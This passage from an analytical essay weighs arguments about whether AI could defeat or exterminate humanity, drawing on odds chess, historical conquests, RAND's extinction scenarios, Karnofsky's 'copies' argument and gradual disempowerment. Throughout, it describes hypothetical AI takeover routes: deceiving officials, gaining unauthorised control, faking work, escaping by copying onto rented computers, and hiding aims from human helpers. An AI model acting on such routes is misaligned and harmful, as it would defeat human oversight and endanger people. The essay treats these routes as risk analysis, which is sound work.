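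But nobody had trained Stockfish to play with pieces missing. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles as AlphaZero, has versions for odds games that are much harder to beat. The results in the table come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), and from *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, a forum post by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the odds programs on his home computers. Each player has a few minutes for a whole game of blitz chess and about a minute for bullet chess.

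| Leela's handicap | Time limit | Opponent | Result for Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Blitz | Hikaru Nakamura, a leading grandmaster | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | Blitz | Nakamura | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Mostly blitz, 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world top 50, average rating 2714 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | Club players and masters, average rating 2166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
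| Queen for a knight | 3 minutes plus 1 second a move | Felix Xie, international master | Won 32–25 |
| Queen for a knight | 3 minutes plus 1 second a move | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster, rated above 2700 | Lost 14–20 |
| Queen | Bullet | Nakamura | Drawn match |

The Leela Chess Zero project reports that a person needs a rating near 2400, typical of an international master (one rank below grandmaster), just to break even in blitz against the version that plays without a queen. Yet an amateur rated 1100 won nine out of ten games against Stockfish with the same piece missing. The clock may explain some of the difference, but much of it comes from how the programs account for their opponents.

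Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, compared two search methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent. An ordinary search assumes that the opponent will find the best replies. When it searches deeply enough to find the correct reply to a trap, it tends to reject the trap, even though a real opponent might fall for it. It won about 35 per cent of games when it examined 800 positions per move, but only 25 per cent when it examined 20,000. Joshi's method stops improving the imaginary opponent's choices after a small amount of search but keeps improving the program's own, so the imaginary opponent remains fallible. This method won 58 per cent of games at 800 positions and 82 per cent at 20,000, and it made the Leela programs about 150 points stronger against people online.

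The side with less material wins these games by creating positions in which people make mistakes, though it would lose against perfect replies. In the slow games in Jerusalem, no player with an accuracy below 97 per cent, as measured by Stockfish, beat Leela at rook odds, and some lost with scores as high as 92. A machine in a real conflict would likewise benefit from knowing how people make mistakes. Chess programs can learn this from huge numbers of recorded games. There are plenty of records of how people fall for fraud, but none of how governments respond to a hostile AI.

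The odds games also give a reason to distrust intuitions about how large an advantage is enough to win. The Leela Chess Zero project now estimates that a player with an extra rook needs a rating of about 2400 to break even against its program in a slow game, although for decades it seemed obvious that a master with that advantage would beat any program. But some handicaps are too great for any skill to overcome, and a competent player with a full set of pieces will always beat a lone king. Nobody knows which of these cases a conflict between an AI and humanity would resemble.

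titotal thinks the imbalance of resources could be enormous if people caught a rogue AI early. It might face all the world's armed forces while still relying on people for electricity. But the blogger grants that secrets, betrayal and new technology, which chess lacks, would favour the more intelligent side. A reader of the blog objected that a malevolent AGI wouldn't announce itself while it was weak. This is a serious problem for the comparison, because both players in a chess match know that the game has started. Humanity's greater resources are useful only after people realise that they need them.

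### Small forces against empires

Unlike a chess player, an invader may be able to recruit the enemy's subjects. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, has written an essay on three conquerors whose small forces defeated much larger ones. He treats their victories as precedents for a takeover by an AI with far fewer resources than its opponents.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men. Between 1510 and 1515, Afonso de Albuquerque seized Goa, Malacca and Hormuz for Portugal with a few thousand men at most.

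Historians emphasise disease and local allies. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed a large part of its population, including the emperor. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs fought beside Cortés. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor, and his sons had just fought a civil war over the succession when Pizarro arrived. Counting only Spanish soldiers therefore gives a misleading idea of the odds.

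Afonso is Kokotajlo's best example, because the peoples around the Indian Ocean had long been exposed to the same diseases as the Portuguese. But Afonso had local help at Goa, and he took ports and sea routes, not the large inland empires. Kokotajlo's examples are also all successes, and leave out failures such as Pánfilo de Narváez's expedition. About 300 men marched into Florida with Narváez in 1528, and only four reached Mexico.

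The role of allies in the Spanish conquest is only partly reassuring, because an AI might also find people to help it, for money or because it had deceived them about its aims. Cortés's allies wanted to be rid of the Aztecs and did not foresee what Spanish rule would bring. But an AI that meant to kill everyone would have to hide that from its helpers until it no longer needed them. The Spanish had no such plan to hide. They depended on local people for food and labour, and millions survived the conquest.

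The conquests also show that an attacker can surprise defenders with an old method if they have never heard of it. Horses, steel swords and the kidnapping of rulers were new to the people who faced them but familiar to the Spanish. When Pizarro seized Atahualpa, he was repeating what Cortés had done to Moctezuma thirteen years before. Atahualpa had no way of knowing about that earlier kidnapping. This is a problem for the novelty argument, but people facing an AI would be less vulnerable to such surprises than the Incas were, because people could consult many of the same books as an AI trained on human writing.

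### Chaos and long plans

Cortés was lucky as well as skilful. He could not have predicted when smallpox would reach the Aztec capital or whom it would kill. Some critics of AI risk think events like this limit what any planner can achieve, however intelligent.

A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow so fast that nobody can predict its behaviour far ahead. Jeffrey Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, argues that chaos sets limits on prediction that more intelligence can't remove. AI Impacts uses the example of a ball bouncing between the disks of a pinball machine. Each bounce makes the uncertainty about the ball's position about five times larger. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, and is as large as a disk. Nobody can measure the ball's position more precisely than the size of an atom, so nobody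 can predict its path beyond those 12 bounces. Even a measurement a million times more precise would extend the forecast by fewer than nine bounces.

A commenter on *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* applies the same idea to world domination. Someone much smarter than a meteorologist would still struggle to predict the weather a year ahead. The commenter argues that in an uncertain world, greater intelligence helps only on average over a very long time and might not decide a single contest.

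But people can often control what they can't predict. Neither a good pinball player nor a beginner knows where the ball will be after 12 bounces, but the good player keeps it in play longer by watching it and using the flippers when it comes near. A machine could likewise revise its plan as events unfolded. Chaos also hampers defenders, who can't predict the effects of their own responses. Still, chaos counts strongly against any story in which a machine works out a long chain of events in advance and then lets it unfold without intervening.

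The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence is less of an advantage in long-range planning than in short tasks. If they are right, a machine might be far better than people at writing a program but only a little better at running a country for ten years.

Whether they are right depends partly on why long plans fail. Suppose a plan has 20 steps that must all succeed, and that a person gets each step right with probability 0.8 and a machine with probability 0.95. The person's plan works about 1 per cent of the time (0.8²⁰) and the machine's about 36 per cent (0.95²⁰). The machine's advantage is much greater than on a single step because small differences in skill multiply. If each step also carries a 10 per cent chance that an unpredictable event wrecks the plan, whoever made it, the machine's chance of success falls to about 4 per cent. The machine will then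 probably fail, though it is still about 30 times as likely to succeed as the person.

This calculation supports Barak and Edelman's conclusion about takeover more than their general claim about planning. An unpredictable world can make an ambitious plan likely to fail even if the planner is far better than any human. That unpredictability protects people less if the machine can repair a failed step, or if people don't notice the failure and the machine can try again.

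### How much intelligence adds

In her list of counterarguments for AI Impacts, Katja Grace questions a more basic and common assumption, that humans dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, and that a still more intelligent machine would therefore dominate humans. She thinks human power comes mostly from shared knowledge built up over generations. In her example, Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, an average person in modern America, can order drinks from across the oceans.

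A machine somewhat smarter than any one person might still be much weaker than humanity. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people of his time, worked on it. Grace says that people who expect a slightly superhuman AI to invent better weapons by itself are confusing what a person can do with what a society can do.

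She also sees where this reasoning could fail. An AI might have access to most of society's knowledge through the internet, and she guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing information and working together. A large number of them could then be more like a society than like Alice. In some fields, too, humanity can do only as well as its best individual. A machine only slightly better than the best mathematician, for example, could solve a problem that no human can.

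Grace also asks how much room there is to improve on human performance. People can already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and even a very intelligent machine probably couldn't forecast the weather much further ahead than they can. There is usually more room in competitive tasks, because success depends on beating an opponent rather than reaching a fixed standard. Conflict is competitive, but it includes jobs such as moving equipment, where extra intelligence may help very little.

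Finally, she notes that more intelligent animals often fail to take control of less intelligent ones. For example, elephants have not conquered gnats. This example is weak because elephants haven't tried. Mosquitoes are a better one, because people have tried hard to get rid of them and have succeeded only in some places. A great difference in intelligence doesn't guarantee extermination, especially of a numerous and widespread species.

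Barak and Edelman also argue, as Grace does, that people will have AI tools of their own. A machine would have to outwit people who could use programs to find weaknesses in its software or to check its claims. Its advantage over people with such tools may be much smaller than its advantage over people alone.

Giving people AI tools may be the best reply to the objection from unforeseeable strategies, because a tool could list options that its users would never think of. Xie and Xiong had to play Leela without help. With an engine of their own and an extra queen, they would have had little trouble. However, Grace expects people with tools to do best in large, one-off tasks, such as science. She thinks an independent AI agent could have a substantial advantage in fast exchanges and rapidly changing strategic situations, where a person would take too long to consult a tool and act on the answer.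 An attack could easily be like that. Defenders would also need to know that the attacker had not tampered with their tools.

### Given time, and in time

Deutsch thinks people are universal explainers, so they could eventually understand any strategy a machine might use. Even if he is right, that may not save them, because defenders need to understand a strategy soon enough to respond to it.

In 1993, Vinge drew a related distinction between "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that runs much faster, and "strong superhumanity", a mind that thinks in a profoundly different way. He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would ever reach a human insight, even after a thousand years of a dog's experience. If Deutsch is right, no mind can surpass ours the way ours surpasses a dog's, so strong superhumanity is impossible. But Vinge expected the prisoner with the slow-thinking masters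 to escape, even though that prisoner was only weakly superhuman.

The odds games show how much difference thinking time can make. In Jerusalem, Leela moved at blitz speed even though its opponents had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. Over a 60-move game, that gave each person about two hours, compared with about five minutes at the usual blitz setting. Leela's performance rating at rook odds, meaning the rating that would best explain its results against those opponents, was 2909 in blitz and only 2321 in the slow games. Leela Chess Zero concludes that the extra time improves strong players' moves by about 600 points, which corresponds to an expected score of 0.97 under the Elo formula. The comparison isn't exact, because the two groups had different players, and many of those in Jerusalem were young and probably better than their ratings. But the effect is large, and it came from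 giving people 24 times as much time to think, without any new knowledge of chess.

Even one extra second per move can help people against a chess program. In the challenge where Leela gave a queen for a knight, strong players did so badly at three minutes a game that Kaufman added one second per move. Leela Chess Zero reports that the program performed more than a hundred points better at the faster speeds, although experience also helped the people in the later games. Their wins took more than 70 moves on average, so the added time came to more than a minute per win. Xiong, the only player to win the prize, had a losing record on his first day.

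More thinking time helps less if people lack a crucial fact. The man in the eleventh century could study the sketch of the air conditioner for years without understanding why it would cool his house. He would learn faster by watching one run, but defenders who learn about a weapon by seeing it used have already been attacked.

By 1536 the Incas had learned to counter the Spanish way of fighting that had baffled them four years earlier. That year Manco Inca, whom the Spanish had expected to rule as a puppet, led a great revolt. His armies destroyed several Spanish relief columns in narrow valleys, where cavalry was most vulnerable, partly by rolling boulders down on them. But by then the Spanish had established themselves in the country and found local allies, and the revolt failed.

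However, defenders can sometimes stop an attack that they don't understand or didn't foresee. A backup protects a company's records from fire, theft and employee mistakes, and also from dangers that nobody considered when making it. Engineers can disconnect a machine from the network without knowing which flaw an intruder has used. Such general defences resemble the exchange of pieces in odds chess, because they limit an attacker's options, including ones the defenders never thought of.

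Defences that don't depend on understanding an attack work only if people have them ready and use them early enough. In the imagined attack on the electricity grid, the engineers didn't need to know how the program had got in, because they could send crews to operate the switches by hand. If the utility had removed the manual switches years earlier to save money, the engineers could still have thought of this, but they couldn't have replaced the switches before nightfall.

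## Routes to catastrophe that need no new ideas

Premise 1 of the novelty argument is that causing human extinction against resistance raises novel problems. An attacker could avoid many of these problems by using existing weapons, acting in huge numbers, getting people to help or avoiding open conflict. A utility that scraps its manual switches to save money also makes an attack easier without any new idea from the attacker. The proposed routes to catastrophe differ in how many of their steps need a new idea and in how they end, with some stopping well short of killing everyone.

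### RAND's three scenarios

RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. The team examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, and asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

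The team doesn't think nuclear weapons could cause human extinction, even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads. People live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, also regards nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk but not an existential one, though he considers its consequences highly uncertain.

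The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the RAND report at length, lists three ways an AI might cause a nuclear war. A government could give the AI a role in launch decisions, the AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could gain unauthorised control. None of these requires a scientific discovery, and people have long known how to deceive officials. The war would not cause extinction because the nuclear arsenal is too small, and an AI with Einstein's creativity would have the same limit if it had no other weapons.

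The team could neither establish that pathogens were a likely extinction risk nor rule it out. Vermeer thinks someone could probably engineer a pandemic that killed nearly everyone it reached, but he expects some communities to isolate themselves once they understood the danger, and an AI would have to find another way to kill them. No known disease both spreads worldwide and kills almost everyone, so this route includes at least one thing nobody has done. It might take a new explanation or just a new combination of known techniques, and only the need for a new explanation would clearly support the critics.

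The most worrying result concerned climate change. Ordinary warming would leave some places habitable, if only near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries, and Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them would make the whole planet uninhabitable. In a passage that The Sociable quotes, the RAND team calls this a true extinction threat and a potential refutation of its own hypothesis, but says it is unclear how an AI would help cause it.

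This scenario challenges premise 1 more than the other two do, because manufacturers already know how to make such gases and the heat would reach survivors wherever they hid. The main obstacle is that people would notice. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned ozone-destroying gas had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, and other researchers soon traced much of the increase to eastern China. An extinction-level release would be more than 10,000 times as large. The attacker would have to hide the release or protect the factories against people who knew what they were for. Critics can reasonably expect those people to be inventive.

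Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would fail to cause human extinction unless it had that objective, controlled the physical systems that create the threat, could persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and could keep going without people to maintain it.

Originality is not on this list, but critics can argue that some items require it. Persuasion usually doesn't, since fraudsters get by with flattery, bribes and false stories. The case is stronger for running power stations and computer centres with no people left, because nobody has ever done it. Engineers understand each job involved, but in a collapsing world an AI would face breakdowns that its training hadn't covered. RAND warns in a separate paper on robots that millions of them may be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. Such an update would let the AI control the robots, but wouldn't necessarily give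 it the judgement to repair a wrecked substation with improvised parts.

The gas scenario may not even require the AI to survive without human maintainers. The Sociable does not list this among the scenario's minimum requirements, presumably because the gases would keep heating the planet after the AI had stopped.

Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. But he says that none of the scenarios could cause extinction by accident, and that each would be immensely hard to carry out.

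### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes) that AIs no cleverer than people would still be dangerous if there were enough of them. He sets aside why AIs would attack and asks what would happen if they did. He counts humanity as defeated if AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

He imagines a system that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky adapts figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who tried to forecast when such systems would arrive. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computers that trained the first system could then run it for

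10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 300 million years. That is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each, which would equal about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The estimate is rough, but a large error wouldn't change the picture much. If each copy needed ten times as much computing, there would still be 30 million of them, over ten times as many as the American armed forces have personnel. Karnofsky expects the copies to earn money and rent more computers, so their number would grow.

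Whether this contradicts the critics depends on what "human level" includes. Karnofsky assumes AIs with "human-like research and planning abilities", and he expects some to have the skills of scientists. A system that can do everything a theoretical physicist does at a desk can create new explanations, so the critics would count it as a true AGI. They can accept his whole argument, because theirs is about machines that can't create new explanations. Karnofsky does give good reasons to reject a different belief, that an AI would have to be far cleverer than people to defeat them.

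An argument against premise 1 would have to work without the disputed creativity. Suppose each copy of an AI can do the work of a competent programmer, salesman or office manager but will never produce a new explanation. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs find security holes in their owners' servers, fake evidence that they are still doing their jobs, make money, and win human allies through promises, lies and threats. People already do all of these things with known methods. Without creativity, the AIs might have to give up the scenario's research into new weapons and more efficient computing, but many rebels have overthrown governments with weapons designed by others.

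The copies would be weaker than an army of 300 million people in one respect, because they would share the same blind spots. A player who learned the cyclic attack on KataGo could use it against any copy of the same version. Likewise, a trick that worked on one of the AIs would work on the others until something changed them. An army of people from different backgrounds would be more likely to include someone who saw through it.

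An AI could also hire an expert to solve a problem it couldn't, and lie about why it was asking. Premise 2 doesn't account for this, since a system that can't originate solutions may still get them from people who can. Critics could correctly point out, as Deutsch did about stock-trading programs, that the creative part is then human, but that wouldn't protect anyone if the expert didn't know what the answer was for. The better objection is that experts may become suspicious, and each additional helper could raise the alarm.

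Karnofsky thinks switching off the servers might not stop a large population of AIs, because they would find computers that people couldn't easily shut down, for example by having human allies rent property for them. He expects some warning signs but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people quickly start fighting when they see a chance of success. He also thinks keeping human-level AIs few in number would not remove the danger, since one that escaped could copy itself onto any computers it managed to rent or break into.

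He also doubts that rival companies' AIs would keep one another in check, because he assumes that they would coordinate against people. He makes this assumption for the sake of argument, and his case depends heavily on it. If the AIs disagreed with one another as much as people do, hundreds of millions of them might side with the human defenders.

### Control before killing

Vermeer's team looked for ways an AI could kill everyone directly. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory (2025) replies that conquerors seldom win by killing everyone. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. The Observatory argues that an AI would likewise need only enough force to make resistance look pointless. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any means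 and at any speed.

The Observatory also complains that the RAND team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three known threats. A reader objected that even a superhuman machine would have a limited set of tools, and asked for an example of a strategy the team had missed. The Observatory answered that whoever controls a population could set one part of it against another, and that killing people under one's control has been easy even with simple technology.

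The occupation of the Netherlands after the surrender supports this answer. Over the next five years the occupiers murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews and met little armed resistance. Their method of rule was brutal but hardly original. Allied armies then drove them out, but a machine that controlled the whole world would face no outside army.

However, most Dutch people expected to live if they surrendered. People who believed that a machine meant to kill them all would gain nothing by surrendering. The machine would have to hide its aim from nearly everyone for as long as they could still fight, which is much harder than the deception an ordinary conqueror needs.

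The Observatory points out that a machine in control would have no reason to hurry and could take billions of years. Critics can reply that the surviving humans would also have time to look for a weakness. But Deutsch's account of prehistory, in which tradition stifled creative people for hundreds of thousands of years, counts against this reply. If he is right, the machine wouldn't need to be more inventive than the people it ruled, provided it could stop them from inventing.

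### People who supply the ideas

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) divides experts' fears into two broad paths, people losing control of AI and people using it as a weapon. An AI used as a weapon does not need to be creative, because its user can choose the target, notice when a plan has failed and think of a new one.

Deutsch's theory implies that a creative person using an uncreative AI could be an effective combination. He warned about enemies of civilisation who use enslaved AGIs as weapons, but such AGIs might rebel. An AI with no creativity wouldn't rebel, and its user could still be creative.

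Misuse becomes more likely if AI gives dangerous people skills that they now lack. Deutsch's estimate implies that at most about 80 people in the world are a serious danger to society. Suppose that one person in 100,000 has the expertise for some terrible attack, and that dangerous people are as likely as anyone else to have it. The expected number of dangerous people with that expertise is then 80/100,000, or 0.0008. If an AI tool gave the same expertise to one person in ten, the expected number would be eight. These figures are invented except for Deutsch's, and an attacker also needs materials, time and usually accomplices. But the example shows how a tool could create a danger without contributing any new ideas.

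In a passage quoted by the Existential Risk Observatory, the RAND team considers it plausible that various human actors could attack with a new pathogen in the future. Defenders would also have AI tools and the creativity of everyone else in the world. That improves their chances, but critics can no longer assume that the attacker is unable to come up with new ideas.

Few attackers want to kill everyone, including themselves and the people they claim to be fighting for. An attacker who did would probably die or lose their supplies before killing the last survivors. Misuse is therefore more likely to cause a recoverable catastrophe than extinction, unless the attacker has an AI that can continue the attack without them.

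### Losing influence without a fight

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their societies without any AI planning to take it. The paper argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well because people vote and choose what to buy, and also because these systems can't run without human work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and roughly 60 per cent of national income goes to workers. Governments have to keep people reasonably content while they need them as taxpayers and soldiers, but would have much less reason to if they lived on taxes from AI profits.

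Competition could bring this about in small steps. A company that lets AI make decisions quickly and cheaply gains on a rival that has people check everything, so the rival must follow or lose business. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could coordinate against the change. Companies that profited from it could spend some of the money on lobbying and swaying public opinion, weakening the political and cultural forces that might have restrained them.

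They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people stay well off but control a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose people control 99 per cent of an economy and AI systems the other 1 per cent. If the human part grows by 2 per cent a year and the AI part by 20 per cent, then after 50 years people are about 2.7 times as rich but control less than 3 per cent of the total. In the absolute case, people can no longer afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

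*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also describes a gradual loss of control with no single agent or defining event behind it. In this scenario, the combined use of many systems weakens society, and people displaced from their jobs eventually can't afford what they need to survive. Protection would therefore have to come mostly from managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's basic needs.

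Few of these steps seem to need originality from a machine, since it only has to be a cheaper substitute for a worker. But Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to become capable of virtually any cognitive task, which would include creating explanations. If the critics are right that only people can create explanations, some human work would keep its value. If Deutsch is also right that most economic value comes from new knowledge, the people who produced it would keep considerable bargaining power. This is the best objection to gradual disempowerment based on novelty. But billions of people don't earn a living from new ideas, so a small class of inventors might keep its influence while everyone else lost theirs.

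Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out human opposition. He argues that they include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down. In his view, people would interpret what was happening, form movements and fight over it. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of technology to an open door, which people still have to decide to walk through. He also thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives.

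There are signs of such a reaction. Axios reported in September 2026 that warnings about AI doom were breaking into the mainstream. However, public alarm doesn't always lead to effective action. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that timing matters, because a strike works only while someone needs the strikers. People who wait until machines have replaced them will have lost one of their main ways to resist. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest for the early stages. The opposition he expects wouldn't have to be especially creative either, since votes, strikes and boycotts are old methods.

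Kulveit and colleagues argue that permanent disempowerment could plausibly lead to extinction, but this is a weaker part of their case. People who farmed their own land could survive without wages until somebody took the land. If machines or their owners tried to evict them all, open conflict would follow, and the critics' premise about resistance would apply again. By then, though, the people resisting would have very little money, influence or industry.

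*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until some shock brings it down. In the paper's example of the second type, set in 2040, AI has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have ruined public debate, and governments spy on everyone. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments that no longer trust one another go to war.

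None of this requires an AI that can solve a novel problem, but it might not end in extinction. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies around the world.

Kasirzadeh's example explains how a collapse could spread but not why nobody would recover from it. The groups that depend least on global trade would suffer least if it stopped, and most economies grew again after the pandemic. She counts an unrecoverable decline as an existential catastrophe even if people survive, but her example gives little reason to think the survivors would never rebuild.

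### The people who are left

The critics' best defence of premise 1 is that killing everyone is a different task from killing most people. According to *Extinction of the human species*, to cause extinction a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of places where people live and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. People would also have to fail to learn about the threat and respond to it in time.

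An attack that killed 99 per cent of the world's eight billion people would leave 80 million alive. If each further attack killed 99 per cent of the survivors, the number would fall to 800,000, then 8,000, then 80, and only the fifth attack would leave fewer than one. The first attack might benefit from surprise, but the later ones would be against people who knew about the danger and had survived it, often because they lived somewhere remote or had behaved differently from everyone else. A method that worked on the first 99 per cent could fail completely on the rest. The attacker might not need all five attacks, however. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, but a few hundred, scattered in small groups, might be too few to do so.

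Hunting people who hide is difficult, although it doesn't obviously require new ideas. In 1944 the Japanese army sent Hiroo Onoda to Lubang, a small island in the Philippines. He refused to believe that the war had ended and stayed in the hills with three other soldiers. One of them gave himself up in 1950, and Filipino forces shot the other two, in 1954 and 1972. Onoda held out until 1974. Searchers using ordinary methods had found two of the four men in nearly thirty years, on a single island. They had other things to do and weren't willing to do whatever it took to kill him. A machine might be much more thorough, but it would have a whole planet to search, and its targets would know that surrender meant death.

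Critics can fairly expect the survivors to keep changing where and how they live, sometimes in ways unlike anything in a machine's training. But the survivors would be less inventive than humanity is now. Scattered groups would have lost much of the shared knowledge that Katja Grace considers the main source of human power, and they would spend most of their time finding food. Even if each of them were a universal explainer in Deutsch's sense, they might have no equipment to test an idea and nobody to pass it on to.

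An attacker might not have to reach them all. The RAND team, as quoted in The Sociable, notes that a capable adversary might combine several methods, and that a small population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. An epidemic, a famine or a volcanic eruption could then kill the remaining people. The survivors might instead outlast the machine if the collapse had cut off its electricity and spare parts.

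The order of events therefore matters a great deal. An AI that began killing people while it still depended on them would destroy its own support and leave survivors who knew they had an enemy. If it first gained control of industry and could run it with robots, it could deal with later resistance much more easily. The critics' argument about scattered survivors is much stronger in the first case.

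The table compares the routes. Its judgements about opposition and outcomes are rough and assume that nothing else goes wrong at the same time.

| Route | Originality needed | Human opposition expected | Likely end state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | None | Prevention beforehand, little defence afterwards | Catastrophe with survivors |
| Engineered pandemic | Some, perhaps only new combinations | Isolation and medical research | Catastrophe with survivors, extinction possible |
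| Heat-trapping gases | None to make them, perhaps some to hide or defend production | Strong once people notice | Extinction if completed, but people would probably stop it |
| Human-level copies | Full human creativity, assumed from the start | Open conflict | Lasting loss of control, extinction possible later |
| Uncreative copies | Little until people change tactics | Open conflict, with shared blind spots to exploit | Uncertain |
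| Misuse by people | Supplied by the attackers | Strong, with similar tools | Catastrophe with survivors |
| Gradual disempowerment | Little at first, much for complete replacement | Political, and weaker as human work loses value | Lasting loss of control |
| Accumulating harms | None | Divided and slow | Collapse, probably recoverable |

Premise 1 is most plausible for routes that begin with mass killing, because the survivors would know what they were facing. It is much less plausible for a machine that could hide its purpose until resistance was hopeless. The heat-trapping gases are the clearest possible exception to the premise, since they would leave survivors no place where they could adapt, but only if the attacker could keep producing them for long enough. Critics who think the premise has no exceptions would have to show that hiding or defending the factories requires a new idea,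 and not just patience, money and many obedient workers.

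## Whether current systems originate solutions

Even if every campaign of extinction would include at least one step that needs a new idea, the novelty argument still depends on no existing machine being able to supply it. Premise 3 is that only a true AGI can originate solutions, and premise 4 is that present systems and their scaled-up successors are not true AGI. If a present system did originate a solution, premise 3 would be false unless that system were a true AGI, in which case premise 4 would be false. Critics therefore have to maintain that no machine has originated anything yet, and results from 2026 have made that much harder.

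### Games without instructions

In March 2026 ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on unfamiliar problems, released ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of abstract, turn-based games without instructions. A player has to experiment to work out the rules, guess what counts as winning and plan how to win. One game resembles a maze with guards and moving patrols, but the player has to find out what the guards do. The games assume only very basic knowledge, such as what an object is.

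Earlier tests in the series used fixed puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that even careful tests of that kind lose their value once developers train systems on material aimed at them. The new test also compares the number of actions a machine needs with the number people need, so a program that finds the answer after thousands of random moves earns little credit.

People can solve all the games in the ARC-AGI-3 test. When the test came out, no leading model reached 1 per cent. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

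The same announcement gave a second score for Astra, 99.9 per cent, which is not comparable with these because it comes from a different harness, the software that connects a model to the games. A model plays a long game through a series of separate requests. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it lets a model carry forward only the notes it has written. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises many reports, including TNW's own, for comparing the 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 per cent, which also came from the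 standard harness.

ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did far better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. OpenAI had noticed the same effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its earlier reasoning. Language models' low scores in early 2026 may therefore reflect poor memory rather than an inability to originate solutions to unfamiliar problems.

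In its notes, Astra recorded the rules of each game in a compact shorthand that it made up as it went along. In a separate trial, ARC Prize let it write and run its own programs. For the maze game, it wrote separate programs to find routes, fight, model the patrols, and compare its predictions with what happened. This looks a lot like the process Deutsch calls conjecture and criticism.

Before the release, ARC Prize expected even successful machines to need many more actions than people. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96 per cent of levels. The comparison group was about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize had not selected for skill at puzzles, so the result doesn't show that Astra learns faster than the best human players.

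An unfamiliar game of this kind demands more of a player than a new instance of a known type, because the player has to discover how the game works. But someone designed each game with fixed rules and a goal to find, so Astra's explanations were small and the designer already knew them. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI, and it says the test does not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

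### Problems that nobody had solved

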